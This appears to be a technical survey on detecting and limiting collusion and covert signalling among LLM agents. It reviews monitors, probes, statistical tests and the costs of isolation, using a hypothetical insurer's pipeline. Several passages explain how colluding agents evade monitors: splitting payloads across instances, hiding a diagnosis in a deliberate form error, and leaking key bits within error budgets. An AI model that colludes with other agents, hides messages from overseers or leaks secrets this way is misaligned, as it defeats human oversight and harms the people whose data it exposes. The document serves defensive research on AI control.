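An auditor can detect collusion by measuring the damage it does, without looking for hidden text. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a group of agents a shared task with a score that a program can calculate. The auditor subtracts the group's actual score from the score it would reach without collusion, and the difference is called the regret. If an honest team would score 100 and the team with a suspected coalition scores 85, the regret is 15. A language model also reads the conversations and judges whether they look collusive. The auditor needs the messages, the actions and an exact statement of the joint goal, but no access to the models' internals.

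Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a private channel and tested nineteen models. Most showed some tendency to collude without being told to, though one of the examples is fairly harmless, with an agent privately telling its partner which task it has claimed. Agents also often planned to collude and then acted normally. A monitor that checks only text would count these cases as collusion, while one that checks only actions would miss the attempt.

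For the insurer, regret could show that workers are steering payments to the wrong claimants, but not that they are leaking the archive key, because every claim can still end in the right decision during a leak. Ghanem likewise argues that, in general, regret works well when collusion distorts the results and badly when a slow channel leaves them almost unchanged.

*Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) looks for statistical links in the text. Mohsin and Rahman describe it as a set of text-based tests over repeated runs, combined into one test that accumulates evidence, with the groups of agents fixed in advance. It needs only logs. According to Ghanem, it adapts only within a fixed family of encodings, and its test environments contained no tools, so it is untested against a sender that switches to tool calls or timing.

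Another group of detectors reads the models' hidden states. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) train a probe, a small classifier that uses these states to give each agent a suspicion score, and combine the scores for the group. In their benchmark, NARCBench, they train the probes on committee discussions and test them on other tasks, including a blackjack game in which agents pass on card counts through public signals. On each of four open models, the best way of combining scores reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack task. No single way was best throughout, so a designer who must choose one in advance might do worse. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts and was given examples of the probes' training data caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

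The agents in NARCBench had instructions to collude. When Rose and colleagues tried the probes on other researchers' environments, where collusion had emerged without instructions, the probes transferred only partially. In one of these environments, the transcripts of just 2 of 229 colluding runs mentioned the coordination, so reading transcripts would not have been a substitute for the probes.

Kaur and colleagues built a monitor for agents that pass each other hidden states. It learns only from ordinary traffic and raises its score in steps. It first checks whether a hidden state is unusual, then whether it changes the receiver's bids compared with a matched run in which the system blocked or replaced it, and finally whether it contains features that are rare in ordinary traffic. The average AUC was 0.993 when sender and receiver came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came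 from different ones. Both averages include runs in which the agents colluded in plain text. The attack used the same fixed vector throughout, so the drop reflects the change of models and doesn't show how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar code. A live system would also have to produce a matched control run for each suspicious decision.

### What the detectors react to

Mohsin and Rahman tested several detectors on committees of three to eight agents that discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. In 1,000 of the runs, some agents had secret instructions to push the group towards the wrong option. The detectors had to decide before the vote, because afterwards simply checking for votes for that option gives an AUC of 0.99.

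| Detector | Access | AUC | Attempts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probe | Hidden states | 0.76 | 7% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Messages | 0.68 | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as a judge | Messages | 0.67 | 25% |
| Probe trained on colluders and refusers | Hidden states | 0.99 | 86% |
| Probe trained on free choices | Hidden states | 0.91 | 45% |

The NARCBench probe has a higher AUC than the judge but catches far fewer attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. AUC averages over all alarm thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than any operator could handle. A designer should therefore compare detectors at the false-positive rate the system will use.

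The refusers in the table are agents that received the same secret instructions as the colluders, plus a note that they had declined to follow them. They show whether a detector responds to the decision to collude or only to the instructions. A probe trained by the NARCBench method on the new data couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUC 0.46). The probe with the 86% detection rate told them apart perfectly (AUC 1.00), but its AUC fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions from the context and scored the same messages again. It had mostly been detecting the instructions, which the insurer could find in the prompt without a probe.

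The last probe in the table was trained on agents that all had the same prompt and chose whether to collude. It kept an AUC of 0.73 without the instructions, so the hidden states contain some trace of the decision. In another test, the researchers trained the colluding agents to pursue the goal and gave them no instructions. The probes reached an AUC of 0.995, although they may have detected some other effect of that training.

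These agents used a private channel to plan how to sway a vote. They did not have to hide a key in their reports, so the detection rates of 86% and 45% don't carry over to hiding a key. Collusion was also harder for text monitors to detect here, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder publicly argued for the target option before the vote.

### What to log and how to link it

The insurer's monitor needs the original wording of each report as well as the senders, order and times in the mix's sealed record, because a worker's attempts to signal would show in the wording that the converter discards. The log should also include each message's length, every tool call and its arguments, and every slot in which a worker stayed silent. Kaur and colleagues give each message and the action that follows it a shared event number, so a monitor can tell which message came before which payment without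 guessing from the times.

A payload can also build up over days. Suppose 100 doctored reports with the 55% wording arrive over ten sessions, ten in each. A monitor that starts over each session gains at most 0.16 per session, compared with 0.5 if it combines the sessions. Ghanem suggests storing a summary for each agent and linking the summaries by a stable identifier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers and finds no benchmark for threats that accumulate across sessions.

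An agent's identifier may not be enough to link related logs. Mohsin and Rahman report that when Makins and colleagues split an attack across several instances of a model, it got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. The insurer should therefore record which program started each agent, which model and prompt it uses, and which secrets it could read. If a worker restarts under a new name, the monitor can then add its new log to the old one. The secret itself is often the most reliable way to link agents' logs, since a monitor can pool every message from every agent that held a particular archive key, from the day the key was issued to the day it expired.

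### Testing the agents together

A permutation test is a simple way to look for coordination between two workers. Suppose each chooses between two wordings in 100 rounds, and their choices match in 60. To see how unusual this is, the monitor shuffles the order of one worker's choices many times and counts the matches after each shuffle. If both workers choose evenly and independently, 60 or more matches occur about 3% of the time.

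That is weak evidence when there are eight workers, because they form 28 pairs and on average almost one pair will match this often by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm below about 1%, the monitor should require at least 68 matches from a given pair. It should also shuffle only among similar claims. Two honest workers may both write more cautiously about large claims, and a shuffle that mixes large and small claims would make this shared caution look like a code.

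A monitor that compares agents only in pairs can miss a split payload, because the pieces may look independent until the monitor has enough of them. Eight workers form 247 groups of two or more, so Mohsin and Rahman use a shortcut. They sort the agents by suspicion score and test the most suspicious one against the rest, then the top two, the top three and so on. In their committee test, this caught 76% of attempts, while using the highest single score caught 86%. The shortcut also needs a score for each agent, so it can't find a code that appears only when several agents' messages are combined.

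A monitor that checks the log after every message needs a different kind of threshold, because repeating an ordinary 1% test often enough will eventually flag honest workers. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy that works like a bet. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, in the earlier example, multiplies it by 0.55 / 0.5 = 1.1 whenever the first wording appears and by 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 whenever the second does. Honest workers use both equally often, so the score's expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, their score then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the log becomes.

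If the workers collude, the score reaches 100 after about 920 reports at its average growth rate. When the monitor doesn't know who is colluding, it can keep a separate score for each of the 247 groups and raise the alarm when their average reaches 100. The colluding group's score alone may have to reach 24,700, which takes about 2,020 of the group's reports, roughly double the delay when the monitor knows who is colluding.

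### Calibration and false alarms

The guarantee depends on the monitor having an accurate model of how honest workers behave. If honest workers start using the first wording 53% of the time, for example after a model update, the same score tends to grow and reaches 100 after about 4,600 reports, even though no workers are colluding.

Ghanem sets the threshold from honest control runs instead. The monitor scores each run and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of honest runs exceeds it. For a false-positive rate of 1%, it needs at least 99 honest runs and uses their highest score as the threshold. For 0.1%, it needs 999. Each run has to include the whole group of agents over the full period the monitor will test, because a threshold for single messages doesn't fit a pooled log.

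This works only while new honest runs resemble the old ones. Mohsin and Rahman found that the guarantee failed when they changed the wording of the prompts, and restored it by setting the threshold on a wording not used to train the probe. The honest runs should also include harmless behaviour that looks suspicious, such as open coordination. The insurer can't be sure that yesterday's live reports were honest, so it is safer to use runs in which the workers have no access to the archive key and therefore can't leak it.

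Even a well-calibrated monitor produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. The table applies detection rates from the committee test to a hypothetical 100,000 runs, 100 of which involve collusion.

| Detector and false-positive rate | Colluding runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on colluders and refusers, 1% | 86 | 999 | 8% |
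| The same probe, 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Probe trained on free choices, 1% | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as a judge, 1% | 25 | 999 | 2% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the first probe's detections from 86 to 70 but prevents about 900 false alarms. If each investigation takes an hour, this saves nearly half a year of one person's work. If only ten runs in 100,000 involved collusion, fewer than 1% of the alarms at the 1% false-positive rate would be real.

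A second test on fresh messages can remove many false alarms, but an honest worker with an unusual style will probably fail both tests. The insurer can also choose a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. For example, it can replace the archive key without proving who was leaking it.

### Partial logs and privacy

A monitor may see only some of the messages, because storage is limited or other companies run some of the agents. If it sees a random fraction ρ of the colluders' messages and these are independent, Ghanem's limit becomes

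detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(ρ × D / 2)

For the 100 doctored reports, a monitor that sees a quarter of the log can gain at most 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Sampling individual messages loses more when the evidence lies in combinations of messages. If the monitor keeps each message independently with a one-in-four chance, it keeps both messages of a given pair only 6% of the time, and all the messages in a given group of six about once in 4,000 cases. A designer who can't store everything should therefore keep complete rounds or sessions, because a quarter of the rounds still contains a quarter of the matching pairs within a round.

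Pooling the logs also brings together material that the rest of the system keeps apart. The insurer's log would contain claimants' diagnoses and might contain every piece of a leaked key. An agent that could read the log could get all the pieces there without needing a collector to gather them.

Much of the testing can run on less sensitive data. A program can extract each report's choice of wording, length and time, replace the worker's name with a stable pseudonym, and pass only these values to the monitor. Investigators open the sealed text only after an alarm. The program has to extract the values before anyone redacts the reports, because redaction could remove the details that carry the signal. The extracted values also limit later tests, since a monitor can't search them for a code that nobody had thought of when choosing what to extract.

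When the agents belong to different companies, fewer detectors are available. Ghanem assumes that no company can inspect another's models, which rules out probes and leaves messages, tool calls and timing. Companies that cooperate could give one another limited, audited access to their models' hidden states. Otherwise, only the shared platform's operator has a log of all the agents, and it should record each agent under an identifier that stays the same across sessions.

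## What the measures cost in useful work

Every measure that slows a hidden channel also restricts honest agents. Workers that cannot talk to each other cannot correct each other's mistakes, messages held for shuffling arrive late, and a fixed form may have no field for an unusual fact. If two designs force senders on the hidden channel to use the same number of messages, the better design loses less useful work, so a designer has to measure these losses too.

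### How to measure the loss

In the basic experiment, a tester runs the same tasks with and without the measure, using the same models, prompts and tools. Both versions should also have the same token budget, because agents that exchange messages usually use more tokens, and extra computation alone can improve answers. For each run, the tester records whether the task succeeded, how many tokens it used, how long it took, and which errors got through that another agent would have caught. To count such errors at the insurer, a tester could put a wrong amount into every twentieth report and see how many of those amounts reach the bank.

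Small losses take many runs to detect. If the success rate is p₁ without the measure and p₂ with it, each version needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks. The factor 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. For a fall from 80% to 75%, n is about 1,100, or 2,200 runs in all.

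Running both versions on the same tasks usually takes fewer runs than giving each version different tasks. The number of tasks needed is then about 7.84 × d / (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of tasks that succeed in one version and fail in the other. If the measure breaks 7.5% of the tasks and repairs 2.5%, d is 10% and about 310 tasks are enough. Language models often give different answers from one run to the next even when nothing has changed, which raises d. If the two sets of results were unrelated, d would be 35% and using the same tasks would save no runs. Running the unprotected version twice shows how much of d comes from this variation.

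A small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none. If both versions succeed on 80 of 100 separate tasks, the true difference could still be about 11 points in either direction.

The experimental design in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) can show how much of a message's value a measure destroys. It tests the receiving agent alone, with the sender's full context, and with the sender's message. It also replays one fixed message so that variation in the sender's writing does not affect the comparison. Suppose the payment agent decides 60% of claims correctly without a report and 85% with one. If a new form lowers the 85% to 80%, it has destroyed a fifth of what the reports contribute. Replays cannot show how workers would adapt to the new form, so the designer also needs some live runs.

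### Isolation

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models from 2025 or earlier and gave every arrangement the same total number of reasoning steps. In one kind of team, the agents worked in isolation and a final step joined their outputs. Other kinds included a star and a full mesh. The table shows average success rates on five of the benchmarks. The whole numbers are calculated from percentage changes in the paper.

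| Task | Single agent | Isolated agents | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Isolating the agents completely lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with a mesh. Replacing the mesh with a star lowered them by at most 5 points, and on two benchmarks the star scored slightly higher. A star is also easier to protect, so there is little reason to allow a mesh for tasks like these. On the sixth benchmark, which tests command-line work, isolated agents scored higher than the star, 35.0% to 27.8%.

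The figures for isolated agents probably overstate the loss in a well-designed system. The final step in that setup only joined the agents' outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote, whereas the insurer's coordinator checks each report. But the insurer's star is stricter than the one in the study, where the coordinator also sent instructions back to the workers over several rounds.

Kim and colleagues also report that isolated agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents in a star. This factor is an estimate, based on the tokens in each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Isolated teams failed 63.0% of tasks on average, only 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed.

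Isolated teams used about 1.6 times as many tokens as a single agent, compared with 3.9 times for the star and 3.6 times for the mesh.

The losses are much larger when no agent has enough facts to decide alone. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City and that the hotels there are ready. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two hold the facts that rule out the tunnel to East Town, so North Hill is the right choice.

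Across 15 models, agents chose correctly in 8–22% of cases before discussion and in 30.1% on average afterward, while single agents that had all the facts reached 80.7%. The accuracy lost by isolating agents therefore depends on how well they use their messages. Without discussion, Gemini-2.5-Pro would lose 45 points, but GPT-5-Nano would lose nothing because discussion had not helped it. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, GPT-4.1 reached 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 98.2% on 18 of the tasks. Compared with those results, isolation lowers accuracy by more than 70 points.

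HiddenBench is close to the worst case because the facts that all the agents have point to a wrong answer, and Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if agents with partial facts usually failed it.

Closing the path for hidden states also reduces useful work. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) ran an adapted HiddenBench on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Agents that passed on their hidden states answered 22 tasks (33.8%) exactly right, compared with 15 (23.1%) for agents that exchanged text. Brito and Baquero consider the evidence for this difference weaker than the evidence for the gain on a score that gives partial credit. A gain of seven tasks hardly justifies leaving such a path open near a secret, since the agents transferred about 279 megabytes of hidden state per task, enough room for 17 million copies of the archive key.

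Controls on who may receive what information vary widely in how much they reduce useful work. Ogundoyin and Ikram's recipient-based filter kept nearly all permitted disclosures, while FIDES completed far fewer tasks with label checks than an ordinary agent did without them.

### Random routing and fewer links

The evidence on random routing comes from debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, had eight copies of a model debate exam questions. In each round, every agent read the answers of either its two neighbours in a fixed ring or two agents drawn at random. GPT-4o-mini averaged 76.3% over five benchmarks with the ring and 76.9% with random routing, using the same number of tokens. Tests on three other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, showed no consistent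 advantage for either method. The spacing of the scores suggests that each benchmark had about 50 questions, so the study could have missed a loss of a few points.

Limiting the links between agents also seems to do little harm in debates. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) found that agents with few links did as well as or better than fully connected ones, while using much less computation. With eight agents and 4 hidden bits per message, a collector that reads two answers per round receives 8 hidden bits, instead of the 28 it would receive if the agents were fully connected.

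In *TodyComm* (2026), limiting each agent in a group of six to one or two links maintained or improved accuracy and saved tokens. Two to four of the agents were trying to mislead the others, so part of the gain came from blocking bad advice. The test does not show that a group of honest agents would do as well with fewer links.

Debates suit random routing because any agent's answer is about as useful as any other's. The insurer could expect a similar result if it picked at random among identical payment agents, but not if one agent specialised in car claims and another in flood claims.

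### Message order and sender names

A batch shuffle changes the order in which an agent reads its messages, which can affect its performance even when it is the only agent reading. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) shuffled the statements in reasoning puzzles. GPT-4o's score rose by 8 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 16, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o worked through the statements from top to bottom, and the shuffle sometimes put them in a better order for doing so. Both models are old, so these figures are mainly a reason to test the model in use.

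When agents speak in turn, their order also determines what each agent has read before it writes. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one strong model in a team with two weaker ones. The team answered 68.8% of questions correctly when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. When the two sides started with different answers and the team chose one of them, it chose the strong model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. Picking one of these two orders at random would lower accuracy by about one percentage point compared with always letting the strong model start.

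The difference was much larger in *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), where three models answered in turn and saw only part of the earlier messages. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ranged from 48% to 78% depending on the order of the models. The average over all six orders was 68%, so shuffling the models at random would lower accuracy by ten points compared with the best order. The two worst orders both ended with the smallest model, and the other four averaged 76%. Shuffling only among those four would therefore lower accuracy by only about two points.

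The first speaker's influence can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the first speaker shifted the other agents' attitudes early in the debate, but their closing attitudes tended to be the same regardless of who spoke first.

These order effects arise when agents build on one another's messages. Claim reports that don't refer to each other can arrive in any order, and the main drawback of shuffling them is the wait for a full batch.

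Removing names can even improve a discussion. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed the labels that told agents which answers were their own and which were a peer's. The labels had made agents more inclined to follow the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. On medical questions without the labels, Qwen-32B gave up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, while it corrected its own wrong answers only 14.9% less often.

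These are relative changes in behaviour during the debate, so they do not measure how much the final answers improved. The labels also distinguished only between "self" and "peer", whereas the insurer's shuffle would hide which worker wrote a report. If one worker is more reliable than the others on water damage, the payment agent could no longer give that worker's reports more weight.

### Shorter messages and fewer rounds

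Shortening messages does little harm to useful work if they still contain what the recipient needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives an example in which two agents must predict whether two connectors fit together. Each agent knows the type of one connector and reports a 50% chance of a match. Both reports are reasonable, but even combined they don't help with the prediction, whereas sharing the two connector types would settle it. If there are only two types, each agent needs to send just one bit.

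A length limit can therefore be strict as long as it leaves room for the facts the task needs. *BANDMAS* (2026) notes that a message's length doesn't show how much it contributes to the task. Its method trains a predictor on replayed runs to estimate the value of each segment, then uses those estimates to decide what to send. In a system that has to resist hidden channels, a program outside the agents should make this selection, because a worker agent could hide bits in its choice of what to leave out.

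In two studies, compression made agents' messages much smaller, but with some risk. *AgentComm* (2026) used a language model to shorten the messages between a base station and a robot. Over a good connection, this halved the traffic to the robot and cut the traffic from it to a sixth, but performance may suffer, according to the paper. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that learn by trial and error largely kept their performance with smaller messages, though they learned more slowly in the harder scenario. Neither result shows how many claims the insurer would get wrong if it cut its reports from 200 tokens to 20.

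The evidence on fewer rounds is better. Wang and colleagues stopped their randomly routed debates after three rounds instead of 14. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy was 77.3% after three rounds and 76.9% after 14, and token use fell from about 57,000 to 12,000 per question. Stopping early lowered GPT-4.1's score on school mathematics by nearly 5 points, but GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better on all three tests it took. Stopping early also narrows a hidden channel, because each agent reads four messages per question instead of 26. At 4 bits per message, a collector gets 16 hidden bits instead of 104.

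Longer discussions did not solve HiddenBench either. On three of its tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod that found a similar weakness in groups of people, who talked much more about facts that everyone had than about facts only one member knew.

Li and colleagues got far better results from a short, organised exchange. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 80.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%. The true gain may be smaller, because the starting scores are suspiciously low; Gemini-2.5-Flash had scored 55.0% over all 65 tasks. But the final scores suggest that agents can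 pool scattered facts under a strict limit on rounds if the rules specify what to share.

### Forms and fixed formats

Several studies have tested what happens when a model must answer in a fixed format, usually JSON, which puts each value in a named field. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that fixed formats lowered accuracy in most tests of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but that recent closed models lost little accuracy.

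*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gives a likely explanation. It argues that filling in a format while reasoning takes up part of a model's capacity, which a strong model can spare until the task itself becomes hard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the same JSON format, but Haiku, a smaller Claude model, scored 36 points lower with it. Detailed instructions in ordinary prose did not produce the same drop, so prompt length was not the cause. On difficult competition mathematics, even Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%.

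A system can also enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it. *The Format Tax* warns that this pushes a model away from what it would otherwise write. But *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that blocking improved accuracy with every decoding method tested when the prompt asked for the same format that the system enforced. In that case, blocking removes only invalid answers. The two results are compatible if much of the harm comes from prompts that don't match the enforced format, or from making the model reason within that format.

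*The Format Tax* reports that letting the worker reason in free text first and fill in the form afterwards recovers most of the lost accuracy. This uses extra tokens, and the system must keep the reasoning away from the other agents, or the free text becomes a hidden channel again.

These experiments test whether a model can fill in a form correctly, but a form can also lose facts it has no field for. Pandey and colleagues' routing program avoided this loss only because it never used the free text. If the form in the evacuation task had no field for the dam, the other agents would not receive the decisive fact, however well they reasoned. Rewriting free text avoids the need for fields, but Dimgba and Williams found that it also alters honest messages.

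### Monitoring

A monitor that reads copies of the messages does not change what the agents can do, but it uses computing power and reviewers' time and adds delay. The calculations below estimate all three for the insurer, using assumed values.

With 400 reports a day of 100 tokens each, a language model that reads every report once processes 40,000 tokens. If it rereads the day's log so far after each new report, it processes about 8 million, 200 times as many. A program that counts wordings can update its totals after each report with very little computation. It therefore makes sense to run the counts continuously and have the language model read the pooled log once a day.

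A monitor that works on copies causes no delay, but the payments may go out before it raises an alarm. If it has to approve each report first, every claim waits for the monitor to read it. Holding all payments until a daily test would delay some of them by a full day.

False alarms take up reviewers' time. Testing each of 400 daily reports separately at a false-positive rate of 1% produces about four false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 250 hours over 250 working days. One pooled test per day with the same false-positive rate produces only two or three false alarms a year. Investigating one could mean reading all 400 reports, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes each, so the yearly total would be about 33 hours. Pooling therefore saves work as well as combining evidence, unless the monitor runs many different pooled tests each day.

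### Why the same measure can be cheap or expensive

Kim and colleagues looked at individual runs to find out why teams did well at financial analysis and badly at crafting. A financial question is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the recipe took only one quick search and every agent could already see the inventory.

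For such step-by-step tasks, using fewer agents is better than protecting the links between them. Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all six benchmarks. The insurer can't merge its workers with the payment agent while the workers hold the archive key, but it could let one worker handle each claim from start to finish.

According to *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, communication helped when the receiving agent lacked useful context of its own. Most insurance claims are separate cases, and a worker with the complete file needs nothing from the other seven. But isolation can make fraud harder to detect. If two claimants report damage to the same car and their files go to different workers, the workers may approve both claims. Fixed code that compares registration numbers across claims would catch the duplicate without opening a channel between the workers.

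With stronger models, isolating agents may sacrifice less useful work on some tasks. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. But their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, and even a stronger model cannot use information that isolation keeps from it.

Results for one model may not hold for another. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to disagree with the rest, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. Designers should therefore measure the effect on useful work again whenever they change models.

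The table lists the losses by measure. Blank cells mark losses that none of these studies measured.

| Measure | Type of task | Loss in task success | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation instead of a mesh | Five agent benchmarks | 5 to 16 points | Kim and colleagues: nine models, but no comparison of the isolated agents' answers |
| Star instead of a mesh | Five agent benchmarks | From a 5-point loss to a 2-point gain | Same study |
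| Full isolation | Scattered facts | 0 to 45 points against free discussion, over 70 against full disclosure | Li and colleagues: 15 models for free discussion, two for full disclosure; tasks chosen to be hard for isolated agents |
| Text instead of hidden states | Scattered facts | 11 points | Brito and Baquero: one small model, 65 tasks |
| Random routing instead of a fixed ring | Debate | No clear loss | Wang and colleagues: four models, few questions |
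| Random routing | Specialised recipients | | |
| Random speaking order | Debate | About 1 point against the better order | Calculated from Xu and colleagues: ten combinations of models |
| Batch shuffle | Independent reports | | |
| No sender names | Debate | | Choi and colleagues measured changes of mind during the debate |
| Strict length limit | Free-text reports | | |
| Three rounds instead of 14 | Debate | From a 5-point loss to a gain of several points | Wang and colleagues: four models, few questions |
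| JSON instead of free text | Reasoning | 0 to 36 points | *Capacity, Not Format*: depends on the model and the difficulty |
| One code per permitted meaning | Unusual cases | | |
| Pooled monitoring of copies | Any | None, but about 33 hours of review a year | Calculated for the insurer from assumed values |

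## Combining the measures in one pipeline and testing the result

The insurer can apply all the measures together in its pipeline. The message counts for this design are calculated from stated assumptions, and nobody has measured them.

The design has to keep two secrets from the payment agent. One is the 128-bit archive key, of which at most 32 bits may leak before the insurer replaces it. The other is which of four diagnosis groups a particular claimant belongs to, which takes only two bits to reveal. Keeping the key out of the workers' contexts would protect it best, but we assume here that the archive's old software requires each worker to enter it. All eight workers may collude with the payment agent and share a code learned in training.

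Together the workers handle 400 claims in an eight-hour day. Twenty need an explanation in words, and the rest fit the form with 60 versions. The workers fill in 1.4% of forms wrongly, a rate taken from the incident-routing experiment because no figure for insurance claims is available.

### The design step by step

Workers start with free-text reports of 100 tokens, and a single report has room for the whole key. Closing the side paths doesn't change how much a report can hide, but all the later counts of hidden bits depend on it, because one shared folder would let the workers bypass the form. The designer goes through the seven channels that Ogundoyin and Ikram list and leaves the payment agent only the messages addressed to it. Fixed code replaces the coordinator, since an agent in that role would receive hidden bits from every worker. Fixed slots and default reports remove the signals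 in timing and silence. The insurer loses little, though it needs a program to catch duplicate claims because workers can no longer compare them.

Next, a converter puts every report on the form. This limits each report to 5.9 hidden bits, so sending the key takes 22 reports. Tie-breaking rules then leave only one correct version of each claim, and a check against the claim files keeps errors at 1.4%. Together, these steps lower the limit to 0.19 bits per report and raise the number of reports needed to about 680. To limit the loss of accuracy, the workers reason in private text before they fill in the form.

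The error rate has to hold during each key's lifetime, not just on average over a month. A day's 400 forms contain 5.6 errors on average. If the workers made all of them in one run of 100 forms, they could leak up to 64 bits of one key, compared with 19 if they spread the errors evenly.

The fixed code then replaces claim numbers with random tickets, removes the workers' names, and sorts the forms in batches of 100. A batch takes two hours to fill, so a form waits about an hour on average. Leaking the whole key now takes about 750 forms, only slightly more than before. The insurer replaces the key after every batch, so at most about 17 bits of any one key can leak.

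That leaves 15 of the permitted 32 bits for free text. One token can hold up to 17.2 hidden bits, so not even one token fits. The insurer therefore sends the 20 unusual claims to human reviewers, along with explanations that the payment agent never sees. At 15 minutes per claim, this takes five hours of staff time a day.

If the payment agent does need the explanations, the insurer has to guess how much colluding workers can hide in them. If they can hide 0.1 bits per token, a group cap of 144 tokens per key allows each worker one 18-token note and adds about 14 bits. Sending the key would then take about 410 forms and 33 notes. But at the upper bound, one note could hold 310 bits, more than twice the length of the key.

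Finally, a pooled monitor compares the forms with the claim files and records which wrong version each worker chose. Suppose 95% of honest workers' mistakes confuse a version with one of three similar ones, and the other 5% confuse it with a less similar one. Three of these rarer mistakes in a row would happen by chance about once in 8,000 cases. To avoid detection, colluding workers have to choose among the three usual mistakes instead of all 59 wrong versions. Each mistake then conveys less information, so sending the key takes about 1,080 reports.

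| Change | Reports for the key | Reports for the two-bit signal | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text at the start | 1 | 1 | |
| Side paths closed | 1 | 1 | Small, because workers rarely need each other's files |
| Form with 60 versions | 22 | 1 | Small for strong models, possibly large for weak ones |
| One correct version per claim, 1.4% wrong | about 680 | 1 | Time to check forms |
| Sorted batches of 100 without names or claim numbers | about 750 | 1 | A wait of about an hour; nobody has measured the effect of hiding details |
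| Explanations to human reviewers only | about 750 | 1 | Five hours of staff time a day |
| Pooled monitor | about 1,080 | 1 | About 33 hours of review a year |

The counts for the form, the check and the batches cover only routine reports. Until the explanations go to human reviewers, a single explanation is enough to leak the key.

### Why the two-bit signal gets through

A worker and the payment agent can use four rare versions of the form to represent the four diagnosis groups. The worker can then reveal the diagnosis group by deliberately submitting one wrong form. Sorting the batch doesn't hide this signal, because the payment agent can still see that the rare version is there. An honest batch is expected to contain 1.4 wrong forms, so the monitor can't treat one more as proof of a signal. If the rare version sometimes appears by honest mistake, the worker can repeat the signal in the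 next batch.

Pandey and colleagues make a similar point about private facts that don't change. A sender can encode such a fact in one message and write the others honestly. Under certain conditions, the encoding doesn't change the distribution of the whole sequence of messages, so a longer log gives the monitor no more evidence.

Current models can learn to send signals of this size, at least in free text. In a simulated security task, Dineen and colleagues paired GPT-5.6 Sol agents whose messages had to pass a monitor. The sender had one of four confidential findings and was instructed not to disclose it, but after 60 rounds the receiver identified the finding in 98.8% of cases.

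According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leaked bits also limits the harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender does not plan what to leak.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact without discussing it.
- The channel carries less information than the most damaging fact contains.

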